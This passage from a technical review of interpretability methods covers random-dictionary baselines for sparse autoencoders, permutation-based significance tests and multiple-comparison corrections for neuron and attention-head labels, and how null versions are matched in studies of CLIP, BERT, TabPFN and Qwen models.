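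Korznikov and colleagues interpret the same geometry differently. They argue that a decoder direction kept this close to its random starting value has almost no chance of aligning with a given concept, so good scores can't be evidence that an SAE has found the concept's true direction. They chose the limit of 0.8 because the decoder directions of an ordinary SAE were still close to their starting values after 5% of training, when explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. They suspect that SAEs in general improve mostly through small adjustments to random directions. If so, the soft-frozen version is a slightly restricted ordinary SAE and should be expected to score similarly. Its scores would then be little evidence of how a random dictionary would do.

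Their experiment with artificial data supports the wider concern more directly, because the true directions were known. SAEs explained 71% of the variance in data built from 3,200 directions but recovered at most 9% of those directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The researchers still describe their work as a call for better evaluation and "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new type of SAE and interpreting the gap on each measure separately, rather than reducing the results to a single pass or fail.

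### Metrics that separate trained from untrained dictionaries

Some newer metrics do give random dictionaries clearly lower scores. Paulo and colleagues' intervention score tests what a latent does to the model's output. They strengthen the latent while the model writes, and a second model estimates how probable the label is given the resulting text. The score is

log p(label | text with the latent strengthened) − log p(label | ordinary text),

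averaged over many prompts. A strong enough push can make any model repeat a few words, which are easy to describe, so they compare only interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, latents of a trained SAE scored higher than those of a randomly initialised SAE, and their own labels scored higher than randomly assigned ones.

Intervention and fuzzing scores had a slight negative correlation across latents. For example, one latent makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. A low fuzzing score can therefore mean that a label describes a latent's effect on the output rather than the text that activates it.

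Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compare latents directly with human annotations of images, without using written labels. Their data are bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of object. For each attribute, they find the latent, or combination of up to three latents, whose firing best matches the annotations by F1-score. The matching score is the average of these F1-scores over attributes.

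They also used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute, for instance by giving a bird a striped belly instead of a plain one or removing an umbrella from a street scene. Their perturbation score measures whether the matched latents switch on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears. If the latents for "striped" switch on in 60% of the pairs and off in 10%, their net gain is 0.5. If those for "plain" have a net loss of 0.4, the score is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Latents unrelated to the edit should switch on about as often as off, so their expected score is zero.

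Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations, using image vectors from CLIP. They ran the same check on three existing metrics.

| Metric | Trained SAEs compared with the untrained SAE and random activations |
|---|---|
| Matching score | Clearly higher than both on both datasets |
| Perturbation score | Clearly higher; both baselines were near zero |
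| Similarity of the images that activate a latent (MS) | Little difference on either dataset |
| How well single latents predict attributes (FMS) | Little difference on birds, but a difference on scenes |
| Preservation of which images are neighbours (CKNNA) | Higher than random activations, but lower than the untrained SAE |

The untrained SAE probably does well on the last metric because random projections tend to preserve distances, so images that were close together stay close. This does not depend on whether any latent represents a concept.

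These results don't contradict those of Heap and colleagues, because Klotz and colleagues randomised only the SAE, kept the trained image model, and did not test labels written by a language model. Their metrics might still give high scores to a random network if the annotated attributes were as easy to read from the input as single words are in text. The metrics also rely on a fixed list of attributes, so a latent for something nobody annotated gets no credit. The check favours metrics that the same researchers designed with it in mind, so it would be more convincing if repeated on other data and with other kinds of random dictionary.

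An untrained SAE gets a higher matching score the more latents it has, so Klotz and colleagues correct for chance by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. After this correction, the matching score of one type of SAE on the bird images kept rising up to 2,048 latents, while its perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger SAEs contained latents that matched the annotations better than chance but often did not respond when the attribute changed.

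## Turning a baseline into a statistical test

Most of the comparisons so far are between averages. Some random runs score well above the random average, so beating that average isn't enough to show that a particular head's label is justified. Testing the label requires the full distribution of random scores and a rule for placing the head's score within it.

### The p-value procedure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a rule that suits almost any interpretability method. To create an AI counterpart to the salmon study, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Some activations correlated with whether the sentence was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. Correcting for the number of tests should remove those correlations, just as it removes the salmon's apparent reactions. The correction doesn't help with effects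 that are large compared with guessing but no larger than a random network would produce. For these, the paper compares the real result with results from randomised versions of the network. The procedure has four steps when applied to a text label.

1. Choose a statistic T that measures how well a label fits, such as the cosine between a head's main direction and its best text.
2. Make B null versions of the material, for instance B pools of random vectors or B networks with random weights.
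3. Run the whole labelling method on each null version and record T.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of null versions with T at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 null runs match or beat a head's score, p is 4/101, or 0.040. We add 1 to both numbers to count the real run. If the label is meaningless, the real run comes from the same distribution as the B null runs, so it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 runs. It comes first with probability 1/(B + 1), or one in six for the five random sets in the Waterbirds test. The chance that p is 5% or lower is therefore at most 5%, however small B is. A small B only limits how low p can go. The minimum is 0.048 with 20 null runs and 0.0099 with 100.

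The paper adds that using null versions with fully random weights eliminates all dead-salmon results. That is slightly too strong, since a new random network would still pass a 5% test about one time in 20.

### Sixty-four heads

Suppose we test the labels of all 64 CLIP heads at the 5% level. If every label were meaningless, about three would still pass by chance, and the probability of at least one false pass would be 96% if the tests were independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a label passes only if its p-value is at most 0.05/64, or about 0.00078. Multiplying each p-value by 64 and comparing the result with 5% is equivalent.

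| Null draws B | Smallest possible p | Smallest p after correcting for 64 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.048 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.63 |
| 250 | 0.0040 | 0.25 |
| 1,279 | 0.00078 | 0.05 |

With 100 draws, no head could pass, however good its label. Passing requires at least 1,279 draws, and with exactly that many, the head must score higher than every one of them. Allowing one null score above the head's own raises the minimum to 2,559. Some 82,000 runs (1,279 for each head) are feasible for a method like TextSpan, which only compares vectors, but not for a method that needs a language model to write and score every label.

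A correction based on maxima needs less computation. In each null run, we record only the highest score among the 64 heads, and then compare every real head's score with these 100 maxima. To pass, a meaningless label would have to beat the highest of 64 null scores in nearly every run, so the chance of even one false pass stays at 5% without any further correction, and 100 draws are enough. The scores must first be on a common scale, which we can get by subtracting each head's average null score and dividing by the standard deviation of its null scores. Otherwise, a head whose scores are always high would determine the threshold for all the others.

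Someone compiling a catalogue of labels might tolerate a few false ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits their expected share among the accepted labels. It sorts the p-values and accepts the k smallest if the k-th is at most 0.05·k/64. With 100 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, so the procedure accepts either no labels or at least 13. The procedure suits a catalogue but is too lenient if a paper's argument depends on one head.

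### Best scores against best scores

Step 3 is to run the whole method because a label is the best match found in a search. Suppose a head's output has one fixed direction in 768 dimensions, and the closest of 3,498 texts has a cosine of 0.12 with it. Nearly four in five pools of 3,498 random vectors contain a better match, and the best match in a pool is typically around 0.13, so the correct p is about 0.8. Comparing the label with a single random vector would give a p of about 0.0004, which would wrongly look like overwhelming evidence. To get the correct p, each null run must search a complete pool and keep its best score.

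Each null run also has to repeat every other choice that depended on the data. If the method tries several layers, or several ways of averaging over positions, and reports the best result, each null run has to do the same. Some choices can't be repeated, such as Gandelsman and colleagues adding sentences to their pool after seeing their first results.

### Four tests for neurons and latents

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) presents INVERT, a labelling method with a built-in significance test. INVERT uses images that people have already sorted into categories. For each category, or logical combination of categories, it computes the AUROC, which measures how well the neuron's activation separates images in the category from the rest. It then labels the neuron with the category or combination that has the highest AUROC.

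No random draws are needed, because the AUROC is a rescaled version of the Mann–Whitney statistic, whose null distribution is known. If the category has nothing to do with the neuron, every ordering of the images by activation is equally likely. With n images in the category and m outside it, the AUROC then has mean 0.5 and standard deviation

√((n + m + 1) / (12nm)).

Each ImageNet class has 50 of the 50,000 validation images, so the AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.041 under the null hypothesis. Any AUROC above 0.58 is therefore significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

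This holds for a category chosen in advance, but INVERT picks the best of 1,473. For a neuron unrelated to all of them, the best AUROC would typically be about 0.63, so nearly every such neuron would get a significant label. Bykov and colleagues don't describe a correction for this search. A Bonferroni correction would raise the significance threshold for a single class from 0.58 to about 0.67.

Their published examples would easily pass a corrected test. One neuron's label combines three categories, covers 1.6% of the images and has an AUROC of 0.82, which is 31 standard deviations above 0.5. Correcting for all roughly 10¹¹ three-category formulas would require only about seven standard deviations. The missing correction matters for weak labels, which are the ones people would want to test.

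*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) does correct for the search, but its formula relies on a stronger assumption. The paper studies TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, on emergency-department records, with diagnostic codes as the concepts. Its first measure is the surprisal of a neuron for a concept, −ln(q), where q is the share of all N neurons whose association with the concept is at least as strong. The second is selectivity, the concept's share s of the neuron's total surprisal over all C concepts. If the surprisals were independent, a selectivity of at least s would have probability (1 − s)^(C−1). To correct for testing two measures on every pair of neuron and concept, Knauer and Rodner multiply the smaller of q and (1 − s)^(C−1) by 2NC.

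Under this correction, a strong association can never be significant on its own. The best neuron for a concept has q = 1/N, and multiplying that by 2NC gives 2C, which is always above 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides the result. They tested the most salient and selective pair in each of four prediction tasks, and two were significant. In one of the other two tasks, the neuron ranked first of 2,304 for its concept, transport accidents, but had a p-value of 1.

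The independence assumption also makes the significant results hard to trust. One neuron had a surprisal of 6.13 for congenital malformations and a selectivity of 0.73, which gave a corrected p-value of 2 in a million. Its surprisals for all the other concepts must then add up to only 2.3, although each would average 1 by chance. The formula treats each of those low values as a separate coincidence. But a neuron that carries little information about patients would have low surprisals for all concepts at once, and one fairly strong association would then be enough for high selectivity. Knauer and Rodner list the assumption as a limitation.

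*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) applies one random reordering of the patients to all concepts, so each patient's activations are paired with another patient's complete list of diagnoses. This breaks any link between neurons and diagnoses but keeps the relations among the diagnoses. For example, every patient with the code for cardiogenic shock still has the broader code for shock. Shuffling each code separately would create patients with cardiogenic shock but without the broader code, and the test would treat overlapping codes as unrelated chances to find a match.

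They correct for searching over many neuron-concept pairs by comparing each score with the maximum over all pairs in each shuffle, and then apply a Bonferroni correction for the two measures. With 4,608 neurons and 660 concepts, a Bonferroni correction over all three million pairs and both measures would need about 122 million shuffles before any pair could be significant, while 39 are enough with maxima. Fewer than 1% of neurons were significant.

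The shuffle tests whether a neuron's activation is related to a diagnosis, not whether the model had to learn the relation. Knauer and colleagues highlight, for example, a layer 0 neuron that responds to disorders of fluid and electrolyte balance, but the model's input already has a feature for such disorders. A null with random weights, like those used for SAEs on random transformers, would show how much of the association comes directly from the input.

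Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, applied the permutation of maxima to SAE latents in Qwen3-1.7B. They compared the model's philosophical answers to introspective questions with its answers to practical requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup. T was the largest difference in mean activation over about 32,000 latents. It was 31.55 for the real grouping and averaged 1.43 over 200 random regroupings of the answers. No regrouping reached 31.55, so p is 1/201, just under 0.005.

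They ranked another latent highest, which they labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and which had a difference of 11.87. Because the null values are maxima, they can be used to test that latent too, and its difference is far above the range of 0.60 to 3.34 that contained 95% of them. But the regrouping treated some 3,600 answers as separate observations, although they came from only 40 prompts and answers to the same prompt resemble each other. Regrouping whole prompts would have been safer, and there would have been enough permutations, since 40 prompts can be split in half in over 100 billion ways. The result also doesn't test the wording of any label, because a latent for long abstract nouns could separate philosophy from soup just as well.

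### What the null versions should keep

A null version should resemble the real material in everything that could affect the score except the claimed meaning. The test result can depend on how much the null version keeps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with probes trained on a network's activations. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing in every layer of BERT, but no layer was distinguishable from 100 randomly reinitialised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers, so the test measures what the trained layers add.

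The usual control for attention heads is a random set of heads, but researchers must decide how closely to match it to the heads being tested. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ran the same tests with two kinds of matching. They studied heads that attend to the relevant part of an image in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They used twelve variants of the selection score to choose twelve sets of 100 heads. The only text label for these sets is "visual heads", but the same matching problem arises for any label tested by intervening on heads.

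They intervened on the heads by steering and by masking. Steering forces the heads to attend to one picture in a grid of four, and the score is how much more probable the correct answer is when they attend to the right picture than when they attend to a wrong one. Masking stops the heads from attending to the image at all, and the score is the resulting drop in the probability of the correct answer, minus the drop for an unrelated image. One kind of random set had the same number of heads in each layer as the real set. The other also matched the real set on how much each head usually attends to images, grouped into five bands.

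| Intervention | Sets that beat all 20 layer-matched random sets | Sets that beat all 20 layer- and attention-matched random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Masking | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Four selected sets that had failed the steering test passed it when the random sets were matched to them more closely, although closer matching might be expected to make a control harder to beat. These passes are weak evidence because the smallest possible p-value with 20 draws is 0.048, which rises to 0.57 after correcting for 12 sets. Steering scores also varied widely among the layer-matched random sets, from −0.34 to 0.84, while the selected sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17. Two earlier studies of visual heads each used a single random set. With a spread this wide, one draw could make the same heads look far better or far worse than chance.

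Kadir and Sonntag reran the masking test for two of the sets, comparing each with 250 layer-matched random sets. A correction for 12 tests requires at least 239. Both of the tested sets beat all 250 random sets, for a corrected p of 0.048.

The layer-matched control tests whether the selected heads matter more than others in the same layers. But the selected heads attend to images three to six times as much as the random ones, which alone might explain a difference. Matching on attention addresses this only roughly, because the selected heads can't serve as their own controls and few other heads attend to images as much. A more direct check was to mask the 100 heads with the highest image attention in the whole model. They scored −0.002, compared with 0.126 for the better of the two sets, so high attention to images is not enough to make heads necessary.

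Sometimes the best control is another set of real components. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three of their latents together, Qwen filled recipes and instructions with invented codes in 7 of 72 answers. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount produced such codes in 6 of 2,400 answers. The size of the distortion therefore doesn't explain the effect, but suppressing any three meaningful latents might have caused it. To test this, they suppressed five other trios with the same combined length, all active on ordinary prompts, and found no such codes in 360 answers.

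The choice of T mattered here too. On a standard measure of broken text, the original trio did the least damage, with 4% of answers flagged compared with 8% to 54% for the other five trios. By that measure, it would have seemed the least important of the six.

### Significance is cheap with enough data

With 50,000 images, an AUROC of only 0.505 is significant at the 5% level for a category that covers half of them, and 0.511 is significant after correcting for 1,473 categories. An AUROC of 0.51 means that the neuron ranks an image from the category above one from outside it in 51% of pairs, so it has almost nothing to do with the category. Given enough data, nearly every neuron will have some significant label, because a trained neuron's activations are hardly ever exactly unrelated to a category.

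The objection applies mostly to nulls that shuffle data. As the number of images grows, shuffled scores get closer to 0.5, so smaller effects can be distinguished from them. The scores of random networks or random sets of heads don't converge in this way, because those networks and heads differ from one another, and more data only makes our estimates of the differences more precise.

A p-value should be reported with an effect size, because with 100 random draws, any result that beats them all has the same p-value of 0.0099. The third probing experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The final layers of a trained Pythia model scored about 25 standard deviations above 100 versions with random layers, but the p-value would have been the same if they had barely beaten all 100.

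Standard deviations can also exaggerate an effect. The two sets of visual heads scored 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the 250 random sets, mainly because masking random heads has very little effect. Masking the selected heads has a real effect, lowering the probability of the correct answer by about 11 percentage points from 99.5%, but the model still usually answers correctly. The raw score, the typical null score and the best attainable score together give a fairer picture than any of these ratios.

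The other safeguard is prediction on held-out data. If a method picks its labels on one half of the images and tests them on the other half, searching through many labels doesn't inflate the test scores, and only the number of neurons still needs a correction. A new dataset is a harder test. For each of 46 categories in another photograph collection, Caltech101, Bykov and colleagues found the neuron that best detected the matching ImageNet category. With no training on the new photographs, a classifier made of these neurons reached 40% to 62.5% accuracy in four networks, compared with 2.2% for guessing. A simple null for this test would be to assign the same 46 neurons to the categories at random.

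Testing a label on held-out images from the same source can miss an error that new kinds of images expose. INVERT labelled one neuron in an image classifier "African chameleon", and the label was statistically significant. Bykov and colleagues then added 100 images overlaid with random text, half of it Chinese and half in Latin script. The neuron's best label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUROC of 0.99. The original images had no category for watermarks, so splitting them differently could not have produced that label.
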